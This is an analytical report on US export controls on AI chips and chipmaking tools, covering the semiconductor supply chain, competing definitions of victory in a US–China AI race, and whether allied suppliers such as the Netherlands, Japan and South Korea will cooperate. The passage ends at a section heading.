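# Can the United States Pursue Victory in an AI Race and Keep Its Allies Aligned on Export Controls?

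## How AI chips are made, who makes them and how export controls work

Export controls are government rules that require a licence to send certain goods, software or technology abroad or to certain users. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to keep China from buying the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and the machines that make them. The US government describes AI as a race it intends to win, and treats these controls as one of its main ways to stay ahead. But American firms make only part of what China would have to buy. Dutch and Japanese firms build many of the machines, a Taiwanese firm manufactures most of the chips, and two South Korean firms supply most of the specialised memory used with them. Each of those places has its own export law and its own trade with China.

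### From a design to a finished chip

A chip is a small piece of silicon that can hold billions of switches, called transistors, wired into circuits. AI developers train and run their models on accelerators, chips that perform very large numbers of simple calculations at once. Nvidia, an American company that owns no chip factories, designs most accelerators. A Chinese newswire report, 财联社's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), put Nvidia's share of the accelerator market at about 90% in August 2026 and the price of a top model at around $30,000. Google and Amazon now design their own accelerators and sell them to others, though both remain among Nvidia's main customers.

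Nvidia sends its finished design to a foundry, a business that makes chips to other companies' plans. In practice, that foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which took a record 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). South Korea's Samsung came second with 5.9% and China's largest foundry, SMIC, third with 5.4%, according to a report on the same data, *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (蘇, 2026). TSMC's lead in AI chips is probably even larger, because AI server processors kept its advanced lines full that quarter, while SMIC's growth came from laptop parts, memory and the lesser chips that surround an AI processor.

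Chipmakers label each generation of their manufacturing process in nanometres (nm): 7, 5, 3 and now 2. The number no longer measures any part of the chip, but a smaller number still means denser and more efficient transistors. TSMC earned 79% of its wafer revenue from processes of 7 nm or smaller in the third quarter of 2026, according to *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (박, 2026).

In the factory, or fab, machines build circuits layer by layer on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. A deposition tool lays down a film of material, sometimes one layer of atoms at a time. Another machine coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical called resist. A lithography machine then projects the layer's pattern on to the resist, and a developer fluid washes part of the resist away. An etching tool uses ionised gas to cut into the film where the resist is gone. After cleaning and measurement, the cycle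 begins again. The whole process can take two months and thousands of steps, according to a note for the American Society of International Law, *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* (2023).

Very few firms can build these machines. McGuire (2025), in his House subcommittee testimony *Protecting the Foundation*, counted five that hold 80–85% of the world market: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. ASML dominates lithography. Applied Materials and Lam are strong in deposition and etching, and KLA in inspection and measurement, according to market researchers at Yole Group. Tokyo Electron competes with Applied Materials and Lam in deposition and etching and also sells the machines that apply the resist. ASML is the largest of the five, with $27.5 billion of a $136.2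 billion market in 2025, or about a fifth, according to TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*.

McGuire, a former White House official who wants tighter controls, puts the five firms' share even higher, at 100% of the market for advanced deposition and etching tools. That is too high because it leaves out specialists such as the Dutch company ASM International, but the market is still concentrated. Chinese toolmakers had 3.2% of the world market in 2023 and 14% of China's. TechInsights reports that they have gained share since then as foreign suppliers pulled back from China. The advanced tools that ASML and Tokyo Electron sell contain parts that only American firms make, so a toolmaker's headquarters does not show every country its tools depend on.

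An accelerator is slowed down if data reaches it too slowly, so chipmakers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), ordinary memory chips bonded one on top of another, next to the processor. SK Hynix of South Korea had 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%, according to rounded Counterpoint Research figures cited in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026). Samsung may since have overtaken SK Hynix. The investment firm Bernstein estimated that Samsung sold $8.7 billion of HBM in the third quarter and SK Hynix $7.6 billion, according to *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026). Bernstein based these estimates on regional export statistics, so they are less certain than company accounts. Whichever firm leads, South Korea supplies about four-fifths of the HBM used in AI accelerators.

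The last stage is packaging. The packager cuts the wafer into separate chips, mounts the processor and memory stacks side by side on a common base, connects them with very fine wiring and seals the package. This process has become demanding for AI chips, and TSMC sells it alongside manufacturing. A finished Nvidia accelerator depends on American design, Taiwanese manufacturing, Korean memory and machines from three countries.

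### EUV, immersion DUV and the work of keeping tools running

Lithography largely determines how small the features on a chip can be, and much of the limit comes from the wavelength of the light. Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines shine light with a wavelength of 193 nm through lenses. "Immersion" refers to the film of water between the last lens and the wafer, which sharpens the image. ASML and Japan's Nikon make these machines.

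ASML is the only company that sells EUV (extreme ultraviolet) machines, which use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. According to McGuire, a laser fires 50,000 times a second at falling droplets of molten tin and turns each into a plasma that emits this light. Air and glass absorb the light, so the machine must work in a vacuum and steer the beam with mirrors, which the German firm Zeiss makes for ASML. If one of these mirrors were scaled up to the size of the Earth, its largest bump would be less than two centimetres high. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts and costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

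No Chinese fab has been able to buy an EUV machine, but ASML still sells some immersion DUV machines to China. Fabs can use these to print lines closer together than a single exposure allows by splitting the pattern into two or more sparser ones and printing them in turn, a technique called multi-patterning. Every extra pass adds cost and another chance of misalignment, so fewer chips on each wafer work. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told Congress that Chinese foundries depend on multi-patterning for their most advanced chips and that it results in low yields and high costs per chip.

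It is less certain how far Chinese chipmakers can get with immersion DUV. McGuire told Congress in late 2025 that China still could not make 5 nm chips without EUV. *Balancing the Ledger*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, said only that the loss of EUV should in principle rule out 3 and 2 nm. When McGuire testified, SMIC was known to be running a large 7 nm line without EUV, which is consistent with both claims. Even fabs that own EUV machines use DUV for most of the layers on a modern chip.

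A supplier's work continues after it sells a machine. The laser in a DUV machine wears out, parts drift out of alignment, gases run low, and an idle tool can hold up the production line. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, which draws on conversations with people in government and the industry, describes toolmakers' engineers who work full-time in customers' fabs, calibrating machines, replacing parts and trying to prevent breakdowns. For export controls, servicing includes all of this work as well as installation, software updates and advice. The servicing business is growing because each tool sold adds to the number that need maintenance.

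A government that restricts servicing can therefore affect machines that were exported years ago, though analysts disagree about how much. McGuire thinks China probably could not keep its DUV machines running without ASML's help, and ChinaTalk cites experts who would expect the tools in advanced Chinese fabs to fail within a year without servicing. ChinaTalk itself doubts this, because most of the engineers who service the tools in China are Chinese and could still be hired if their employers withdrew. Parts would be harder to replace than people, especially lasers for lithography, though unauthorised vendors and Chinese laser makers might fill some of the gap. Advanced Chinese fabs kept running after American companies stopped servicing them in 2022, but that does not settle the question because Dutch and Japanese companies had not withdrawn their engineers.

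### How a US export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces US export rules for goods with both civilian and military uses. Exporters first check the Commerce Control List, which sorts products by technical performance and gives each entry a code. In 2022, BIS created code 3A090 for high-performance chips and 3B090 for certain chipmaking tools. The code and the destination determine whether the exporter needs a licence. The US government restricts only a small part of the country's exports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, and a product can fall under the regulations without being on the control list.

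An exporter who needs a licence applies to BIS, which judges the application by a standard set in advance. Sometimes BIS weighs each case on its merits. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses unless the applicant gives it a reason to approve. Under a policy of denial, it refuses every application of that kind. Press coverage tends to describe both the presumption and the policy of denial as "bans".

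In addition to the control list, which covers products, the United States keeps an Entity List of buyers. It names companies, laboratories and other bodies, mostly foreign, that US officials have reasonable cause to believe are acting, or may come to act, against American security or foreign policy interests. Supplying a listed entity requires a licence even for goods that other buyers in the same country might get without one, and the entity's entry states how strictly BIS will review applications. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides who is listed. It can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

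An export control can cover a whole country or only named users, and Washington tried both between 2018 and 2020. It targeted named users through the Entity List, adding the memory maker Fujian Jinhua in 2018 and SMIC in 2020. Fujian Jinhua nearly went out of business after it was listed. The countrywide control came in 2019, when the first Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government to keep EUV machines from every buyer in China.

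Suppliers prefer named-user controls because they leave most trade unrestricted. However, a buyer can set up a new subsidiary faster than officials can list it. McGuire argues that lists alone will therefore never keep pace with China's expansion. A countrywide control prevents buyers from evading restrictions this way, but it also stops sales to factories that make ordinary chips for cars and washing machines, so toolmakers lose more business.

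BIS also restricts some sales based on how the product will be used. An exporter that knows a product is going to a Chinese fab that makes advanced chips needs a licence, even if the product would not otherwise require one. This means BIS does not have to name every such fab, but sellers must do much of the work of identifying them.

### The controls of October 2022

The measures of 2018 to 2020 targeted individual companies or a single machine. The current policy began on 7 October 2022, when the Biden administration published the rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). Three weeks earlier, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had explained the change in aim. He said the United States had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but in advanced chips it now had to "maintain as large of a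 lead as possible".

The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips, computers containing them and a set of chipmaking tools anywhere in China, with a presumption of denial for most applications. BIS agreed to review applications case by case for Chinese factories of companies headquartered in the United States or certain partner countries. BIS also added the control on supplies to advanced fabs and used the foreign direct product rule to extend its controls to some goods made abroad with American technology.

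The rule also required American citizens and companies to get a licence to support the production of advanced chips in China, including by servicing a machine that contained nothing American. Within weeks, many American executives and engineers in China's chip industry had resigned, lost their jobs or moved to other posts. BIS expected about 1,700 extra licence applications a year, nearly all for chips and computers. Citing urgency, it skipped the usual public comment before the rule took effect, and the tool controls applied from the first day.

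No allied government had agreed to adopt comparable restrictions. The Bureau of Industry and Security described the new controls as "unilateral" and committed to replacing them if an international export control regime adopted its own. Seven months earlier, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, 37 other governments had joined Washington in restricting high-technology exports to Russia. Bown (2023) pointed out in *The Return of Export Controls* that the Biden administration acted alone on China. SWP, a German foreign policy institute, noted that the allies had neither explicitly consented to the measures nor committed to joining them. The press did not report until December that the Netherlands and Japan had agreed to adopt restrictions of their own.

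The American controls affected allied chipmakers from the start. BIS claimed authority over some foreign-made goods and over tools already in foreign-owned fabs, so TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix needed American permission to keep operating their Chinese plants, and BIS gave them one-year licences. Among toolmakers, the burden fell on American companies. KLA expected to lose nearly $900 million of revenue in 2023, according to The Diplomat (2023), while ASML and Tokyo Electron could keep selling much of what their own governments allowed. Some of that difference remains even though BIS tightened its rules in 2023 and again in December 2024, because ASML and Tokyo Electron are still allowed to service tools in advanced Chinese fabs that their American competitors are barred from servicing.

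The United States thus began a policy that it could not complete alone. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, concludes that it cannot slow China substantially without the countries that make memory chips and chipmaking machines. Can the United States pursue victory over China in AI and still keep those countries' export controls aligned with its own, or does pursuing victory weaken the cooperation it needs to win?

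## What victory in an AI race could mean, and the argument that it conflicts with alliance

Whether the United States can win an AI race and keep its allies aligned depends on what it is trying to win. When the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a powerful language model in January 2025, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment", according to *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026). Six months later, the Trump administration put "Winning the Race" on the cover of its AI strategy, *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025), and likened the contest to the space race. The race to the Moon had a recognisable end, but neither governments nor companies have a clear idea of what winning in AI would look like, according to Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*. People use "winning" to mean at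 least five different outcomes, each of which would require something different from allies.

### Five outcomes that people call victory

Trump's advisers have mostly described victory as a share of the world market. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, said in September 2025 that "the metric is market share", according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). David Sacks, the president's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had said in June 2025 that the United States would have won if American technology made up 80% of global computing power in five years, according to MeriTalk's *Sacks Lays Out How US Can Win AI Race, Warns of Repercussions*.

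Sacks kept the 80% figure but changed what it measured. In July he spoke of American companies holding 80% of the AI market, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, quote him on 80% of the world using the American "tech stack", meaning the chips, models and applications together. Krishnan suggested counting tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, but a reliable count for Chinese systems would be hard to get.

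Measured by computing power, the United States has probably passed 80% already, since Nvidia alone has a larger share of accelerator sales. The victory Sacks described would therefore mostly mean keeping the country's current position. Allies matter to this victory as customers and as manufacturers of Nvidia's chips and memory, but maintaining a large market share does not obviously require them to withhold anything from China.

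A lasting lead in capability is a different aim. Jake Sullivan called in 2022 for as large a lead as possible. The most precise version is in *2028* (2026), in which Anthropic, an American AI developer, calls for the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. With that lead, China would not match a major American advance released in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. One could test for such a lead by counting the months between an American model and the first Chinese model to match it. The answer would vary with the task, and one would first have to settle which capabilities to compare, how large a lead is needed and for how long, questions Bauschard (2026) raises in *The Race to What?*

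This victory would require allies to withhold products from China as well as make them. Anthropic wants governments to close gaps in the controls on immersion DUV machines and their servicing, which would mainly affect ASML. In a September 2026 essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking tools. Beijing dismissed the essay as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

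Others focus on China's supply of computing power, or "compute". Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor that could let China catch up. Feith, in a paper for the Hudson Institute, also expects compute to decide the contest. Keeping compute from China is strictly a means to victory, and CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* treats export controls as half of a strategy that also includes building up American capacity. But officials might adopt the means as a goal because chips are easier to count than capabilities. Success would then mean a high ratio of American to Chinese compute. This version of victory depends more directly than any other on the Dutch, Japanese, Taiwanese and South Korean firms that could supply China.

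Some people think the arrival of a single system would settle the contest, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could outthink the smartest humans. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how this idea entered American policy. After the release of ChatGPT, key members of the Biden administration began to worry about AGI. People in Washington policy circles came to believe that it would arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", or lasting dominance. They therefore concluded that the United States had to slow China down, and that chips were the way to do it.

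It is unclear how anyone would recognise this victory. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that a military lead in AI would last only if the leader used it to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research or threaten it into permanent submission. However, allies would have to keep chips and tools from China for a shorter time, only until the decisive system existed. A government might give up Chinese sales for three years even if it would never do so for thirty.

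The last possibility is a joint win, in which the allies are among the winners. The White House used this language in the Action Plan, and Anthropic writes of a lead for "democracies". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress before their governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian ones. To check for a joint win, one would add up the partners' strengths, including ASML's monopoly on EUV machines and TSMC's share of the foundry market, regardless of which partner controlled them.

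A joint victory would require the most from allies, because they would have to want it, and they would presumably expect a share of the profits and the decisions. The proposed versions of victory would give them less. In the scenario that Anthropic hopes for, every leading AI laboratory in 2028 is American and American AI is the backbone of the world economy. Allies would be safer in that world than in one led by China, but they would still be suppliers and customers.

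### What the Action Plan asks of allies

The White House plan refers to both American dominance and a joint win with allies, sometimes in the same paragraph. It opens with Trump's statement that the United States must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The introduction, which Sacks signed with Michael Kratsios and Marco Rubio, begins with a race for "global dominance". Two sentences later, the three officials call it imperative "that the United States and its allies win this race". They then say that American AI should become the worldwide "gold standard" and that Washington should ensure its allies build on American technology. By the end of the introduction, they describe the race as "America's to win" without mentioning anyone else.

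In the third part of the plan, on diplomacy and security, the White House calls for turning the American lead into "an enduring global alliance" by exporting US chips, models, software and standards to every country willing to join. One stated purpose is to stop rivals from making allies dependent on rival technology. The White House does not consider there that allies might also worry about depending on American technology.

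The White House sets out its proposals on export controls under the heading "Align Protection Measures Globally". It first says that the United States should encourage partners and allies to follow its controls and not to "backfill", which means selling China what American firms may no longer sell it. It then threatens allies that do backfill, saying that the United States should use tools such as secondary tariffs, which penalise a country for its trade with another, and the foreign direct product rule that it applied to China in 2022.

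The recommendations under this heading are mostly about persuasion. Under them, American departments would share information with allies about protecting technology and draw up a diplomatic plan to "induce key allies" to adopt matching controls across the supply chain. The departments would also seek agreements among groups of willing countries, rather than rely solely on treaty bodies that include everyone. These agreements would cover existing American controls "and all future controls", so an ally that signed would be promising to match rules Washington had not yet written. A final recommendation is to ensure that allies adopt American controls and to work with them on new ones.

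Allies would help decide what to restrict only through joint drafting. Everywhere else, alignment means that they move towards American rules. The White House mentions "incentives" for them without naming any, and this part of the plan contains no offer to compensate firms such as ASML or Tokyo Electron for lost sales. It also recommends new American controls on the component systems inside chipmaking tools, many of which neither the United States nor its allies controlled in July 2025, so allies would have more controls to match.

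The plan is useful evidence of how the administration understood alliance. Allies would share in the victory, but Washington would choose most of the terms and could punish a partner that kept to its own terms. Strategy documents are weaker evidence of what a government will do, since officials can threaten tariffs that they never impose.

### The objection that there is no single race

In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), Colin Kahl, who directs Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies, argues that the United States and China are competing in several areas at once rather than in one contest with one winner. These areas are the most advanced models, the chips and data centres that run them, the technology and standards that other countries adopt, and the use of AI in robots, factories, vehicles and weapons. A lead in one area does not automatically bring a lead in another.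 Kahl thinks the most likely result is "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which American firms provide the most advanced services while Chinese firms spread cheaper technology around the world and put AI into machines.

In 2025, Kahl had made a related case with Jim Mitre in *The Real AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs. They counted five races. Four are to build AGI, to shape the technology the rest of the world uses, to bring AI into the armed forces, and to bring it into the economy. The fifth is a "race to the bottom" on safety, which both countries should try to avoid. They recommended strict export controls for the race to AGI but different policies for the others, such as tax credits for industrial robots and government-backed finance for data centres in poorer countries.

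A comparison of the whole industry supports this picture. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds et al., 2026) divides AI into eight layers, from raw materials to applications, and compares China with the United States and a group of partners that it calls the G7+. The American-led group dominates semiconductors, cloud computing and digital services, and has a slight edge in communications networks. China dominates critical raw materials and connected devices, and leads in energy. The two sides are even in AI models, the layer people usually mean when they speak of a race.

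Arbel and Tokson go further and deny that there is a race at all. They argue that AI has no finish line and that knowledge leaks, so a leader who speeds up often speeds up its rivals too. The American company OpenAI revealed little about how o1 worked when it released the model in September 2024, but the release showed that giving a model more time to reason could produce large gains. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. Being first may also be worth less than politicians assume. Sweet (2026) reports in *Who’ll win AI race?* that the economist Jason Furman expects it to matter only in some areas.

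The critics are right that an AI race has no finish line, and even Anthropic concedes that the word "race" wrongly suggests one. Chip controls can still be useful, because a country can lead a contest that has no end, and Kahl regards compute as America's most significant advantage. The bigger consequence is for allies, because if nobody can say when the race is over, ASML can't be told when it may sell freely to China again. A Dutch minister who agrees to help America win is making an open-ended commitment that later ministers will have to keep.

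### The argument that the pursuit of victory undermines alliance

The case against combining the two aims has four premises:

1. The victory that the United States seeks requires keeping China well behind in advanced chips.
2. The United States cannot do that without allied suppliers.
3. It cannot compel their lasting cooperation at an acceptable cost.
4. The pursuit of American dominance gives them reasons to refuse that cooperation when they are free to choose.

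If all four are true, the United States needs willing allies to win, but the way it tries to win makes them less willing.

Even if this argument is right and allies have a reason to refuse, cooperation need not collapse, because a government that resents American dominance may still fear China more or depend on American troops. The argument implies only that there will be friction and that the United States will have to offer allies more and more for their cooperation.

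The argument also works only if "victory" means the same thing throughout. Someone might argue that the United States must hold China back in chips because the first country to reach AGI will dominate the world, but that allies will refuse to help because American companies want 80% of the market. Victory means reaching AGI first in the first claim and winning market share in the second. South Korea might dislike the prospect of an American monopoly and still want to keep a decisive weapon from Beijing. The argument is weakest when the victory is a joint one, because allies have less reason to resist a win that is partly theirs. But that depends on whether Washington shares decisions with them, and the Action Plan gives them little say.

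### Does victory require keeping China behind in chips?

A country can fall behind in chips because it cannot buy them or because it cannot make them, and the difference matters most if victory means market share. Krishnan defended some sales of American chips to China, arguing that they take revenue from Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, and so slow its progress. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued that sales would keep China dependent on American hardware and that tighter controls would only speed its move to self-reliance. Trump took a similar position in December 2025 when he allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Amodei replies that American chips help Chinese companies improve models that then compete with American ones. Anthropic adds that if American chips meet demand inside China, Huawei can export its older chips to poorer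 countries. Both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would use them.

Both effects are plausible, and neither side has shown which is larger. But they disagree about selling finished chips, and wanting a large American market share is no reason to help Huawei's manufacturers. An official who hopes Chinese companies will keep buying from Nvidia should be especially keen to stop SMIC from getting the machines it would need to make substitutes for Nvidia's chips. So even the mildest version of victory gives Washington a reason to restrict chipmaking tools, the products for which it depends on the Netherlands and Japan. The main counterargument is Huang's point about self-reliance, which applies to tools as well as chips. Anthropic answers that Beijing began its largest chip programmes years before the controls and would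 presumably have continued them anyway.

If victory means a lasting lead in capability, the best argument for limiting China's supply of chips is that an advantage in compute compounds. A laboratory with more compute can run more experiments and find better methods sooner, and as AI takes over more of the research, the same chips can also run the AI systems that do it. Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which could make its research about 1.9 times as fast. Research speed rises less than proportionally with compute, but the advantage is still large if it continues for years. Anthropic also points to executives at leading Chinese laboratories who name the shortage of compute as a chief constraint and blame export controls for it.

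The performance of Chinese models makes the controls look much less effective. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from 12–14 months, and notes that it narrowed while Washington was tightening the controls. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes how DeepSeek's success with far less computing power in early 2025 led many people to question whether leading models needed huge numbers of advanced chips. In July 2026 another Chinese model, Kimi K3, beat the leading American systems on several benchmarks, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

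Anthropic's explanation is that Chinese laboratories evaded the controls. American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced chips to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which was possible because American law covered the sale of chips but not their rental. Chinese developers also trained their models on answers from American models, a technique called distillation. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its models. The Bureau of Industry and Security restricted the rental of American compute abroad in November 2026, too recently for the effect to show in any model.

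The controls may have failed because chips matter less than the controls' defenders thought, or because China got the chips anyway, and these facts fit both accounts. But for the argument about allies, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. A narrow gap in models despite a wide gap in chips suggests that limiting China's chips is not enough to secure a lead. It does not show that the United States could keep a lead of a year or more if China had as many chips as it wanted. If a lasting lead is possible at all, it probably requires chip controls.

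The more damaging objection is that a lasting lead may be impossible. Caixin Global's *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (2026) notes that governments can count chips and stop them at a border, but nobody can recall a model once its developer has released it for download, and distillation leaves almost no trace. Arbel and Tokson accept that leads in EUV lithography and stealth aircraft have lasted for decades, because they rest on factories, capital and practical skill, but they think models are different. If they are right, allies would be giving up sales to preserve a lead in models that the United States can't keep, while the lead in chipmaking tools, which can last, belongs partly to the allies themselves.

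Those who expect a decisive system think compute matters most at one moment. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 note, centres on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. If models can soon build their successors without human help, and if that gives the leader an advantage no rival can overcome, the side with more compute at that point has a great deal to gain. Amodei's call to slow down strengthens the case for controls because, on this view, the United States can risk developing AI more carefully only if China is slowing down too.

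In May 2026, Arbel and Tokson doubted that self-improvement would produce so large an advantage, because adding compute had so far brought diminishing returns and progress would run into limits on hardware and electricity. In September, Amodei reported that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. His report makes it much more credible that AI can speed up its own development. It gives less support to the claim that this would give one country a decisive advantage, because Chinese laboratories can use AI in their research too. The Asia Society points out that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, and Parrack warns that China could erase much of the American lead overnight by stealing models or research secrets. Still, anyone who thinks a decisive system is possible has a strong reason to keep China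 short of chips before it arrives.

A joint win supports a weaker form of the requirement. Semiconductors are one of the few layers that the United States and its partners dominate, so they clearly share an interest in protecting that position, but they may disagree about how far to hold China back. ASML's sales of older machines to Chinese factories bring income to a member of the coalition and help pay for the company's research. American officials can treat those sales as leakage if only the United States has to win, but if the whole coalition does, they have to weigh the benefit to a partner against the help to China. Partners may reasonably prefer a smaller lead that costs them less.

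When victory simply means keeping compute from China, the requirement is true by definition, and what remains to ask is how far controls can widen the gap. Published estimates vary widely because they measure different things:

- In a comparison of single chips, Feith rates Nvidia's best products at five to eight times the power of Huawei's and thinks the difference could reach 17 times by 2027. ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* projects 26 times for the chips that the two companies will release that year.
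- In total output, Anthropic cites an analysis that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.
- In computing power already in use, the gap is smaller, because Chinese companies also buy, rent and smuggle American chips. Parrack puts the American advantage at about nine to one. Kahl's figures, about 70% of the world total for American firms and 10% for Chinese ones, imply seven to one.

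Rhodium Group has estimated how policy might change the last of these. It compared the computing power installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad, under two scenarios. In one, Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent American compute through American cloud providers. In the other, the United States stops H200 sales and cracks down on rental and smuggling.

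| US compute as a multiple of China's | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Tighter controls | 12 | 17 | 5 |

In 2027, the size of the American lead depends mostly on American decisions about chips, and strict enforcement makes it much larger. By 2030, the lead under strict controls depends mainly on how many chips China can make. If Chinese production grows quickly, strict controls leave the United States five times ahead, no better than loose controls would if production grew slowly. Washington can tighten its rules on chip sales and rentals by itself, but the growth of China's chip factories also depends on machines, parts and engineers from the Netherlands and Japan.

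## Dependence and backfilling: can the United States restrict China alone?

The second premise of the argument is that Washington cannot keep China well behind in chips without allied suppliers. Whether this is true depends on which products China can replace and how quickly. According to McGuire, the three largest American toolmakers sold China more than $20 billion of equipment in 2024, while ASML sold over $11.5 billion and Tokyo Electron over $5.5 billion. Sales this large suggest that the United States could hold back Chinese chipmaking alone, but if a Chinese factory can buy a similar machine from a non-American supplier, an American ban delays the factory by a few months and the American seller loses a customer.

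### Market share and chokepoints

A chokepoint is a product with so few makers that a refusal to supply it stops the buyer for a long time. The sponsors of the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress that would push allies to adopt American controls, use the word for tools that adversaries cannot build themselves (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act*, 2026). That definition leaves out time, the subject of most of the disagreement. A better test is how long the buyer would need to find another seller, build the product or manage without it. A company with 60% of a market has no chokepoint if a rival can expand within a year, but the only maker of a product can have one even if the market is tiny.

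EUV machines pass this test easily. ASML is the only seller, and in late 2024 its chief executive estimated that China was 10 to 15 years from making machines as good as ASML's best. Reuters reported a year later that China had built a prototype, but production was still years away, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). The prototype makes the longer end of that range less likely.

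Immersion DUV is a less clear case. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) reported that ASML had 98.7% of the market in June 2026, and that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then expected China to reach commercial-scale production in the mid-2030s. A month later, news outlets reported that Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in 2023, had started making immersion machines. It planned to produce about five in 2026 and twenty in 2027, for SMIC, its rival Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that the first five had already reached factories for testing on 28 nm production.

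Five machines on trial are not commercial-scale production, though ChinaTechNews.com presented the trial as an embarrassment for the forecasters. By McGuire's count, China bought 90 immersion machines from ASML in 2024, so even the twenty planned for 2027 would meet less than a quarter of that demand. They may also be too imprecise for the multi-patterning that 7 nm AI chips require. JP Morgan analysts pointed out that a factory also needs speed, reliability and a high yield over thousands of wafers.

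James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, gave 2038 as the date for a viable Chinese machine that can make 7 nm chips. He also noted that Chinese suppliers have under 1% of the market for the resist that immersion machines use, so a Chinese machine would probably still need foreign resist. Nobody can forecast Chinese engineering 12 years ahead with much confidence, but for the next few years China's AI chips will almost certainly depend on ASML's machines, including those already in Chinese factories.

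High-bandwidth memory is also a chokepoint, though perhaps a shorter-lived one. The United States restricted its sale to all of China in December 2024 (CSIS, *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*). CXMT is trying to make its own, but 박 (2026) reports in *중국 반도체 '새 장정' 7년…DUV 장비 자립 시동* that the company will struggle to mass-produce even the older HBM3 and HBM3E generations within two or three years.

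A stockpile can delay the effect of export controls. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cites an analysis estimating that Huawei could make 800,000 of its best AI chips in 2025 because it had memory in stock. Production would then fall to around 300,000 in 2026 if memory remained scarce. The US government's estimate for 2025 was much lower, at no more than 200,000. Whichever estimate is right, Washington could not maintain this chokepoint alone, because most of the world's supply of this memory comes from South Korea.

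Etching tools fail the test. Applied Materials and Lam sell them, but so does Tokyo Electron, and according to ChinaTalk, Chinese etching and deposition tools are at or near the standard that advanced chips require. Chinese machines may be slower, and their makers could not replace a whole fleet of tools immediately. Still, an American ban might delay a factory by only months if Tokyo Electron had machines to spare, and perhaps by a few years if the factory had to wait for Chinese ones.

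This is a problem for Washington, because Applied Materials and Lam are strongest in etching and deposition. KLA's inspection machines are probably the closest the United States has to a chokepoint, although Tokyo Electron competes with KLA on some of them. The Netherlands makes the machines that China would find hardest to replace.

### Dependence runs in both directions

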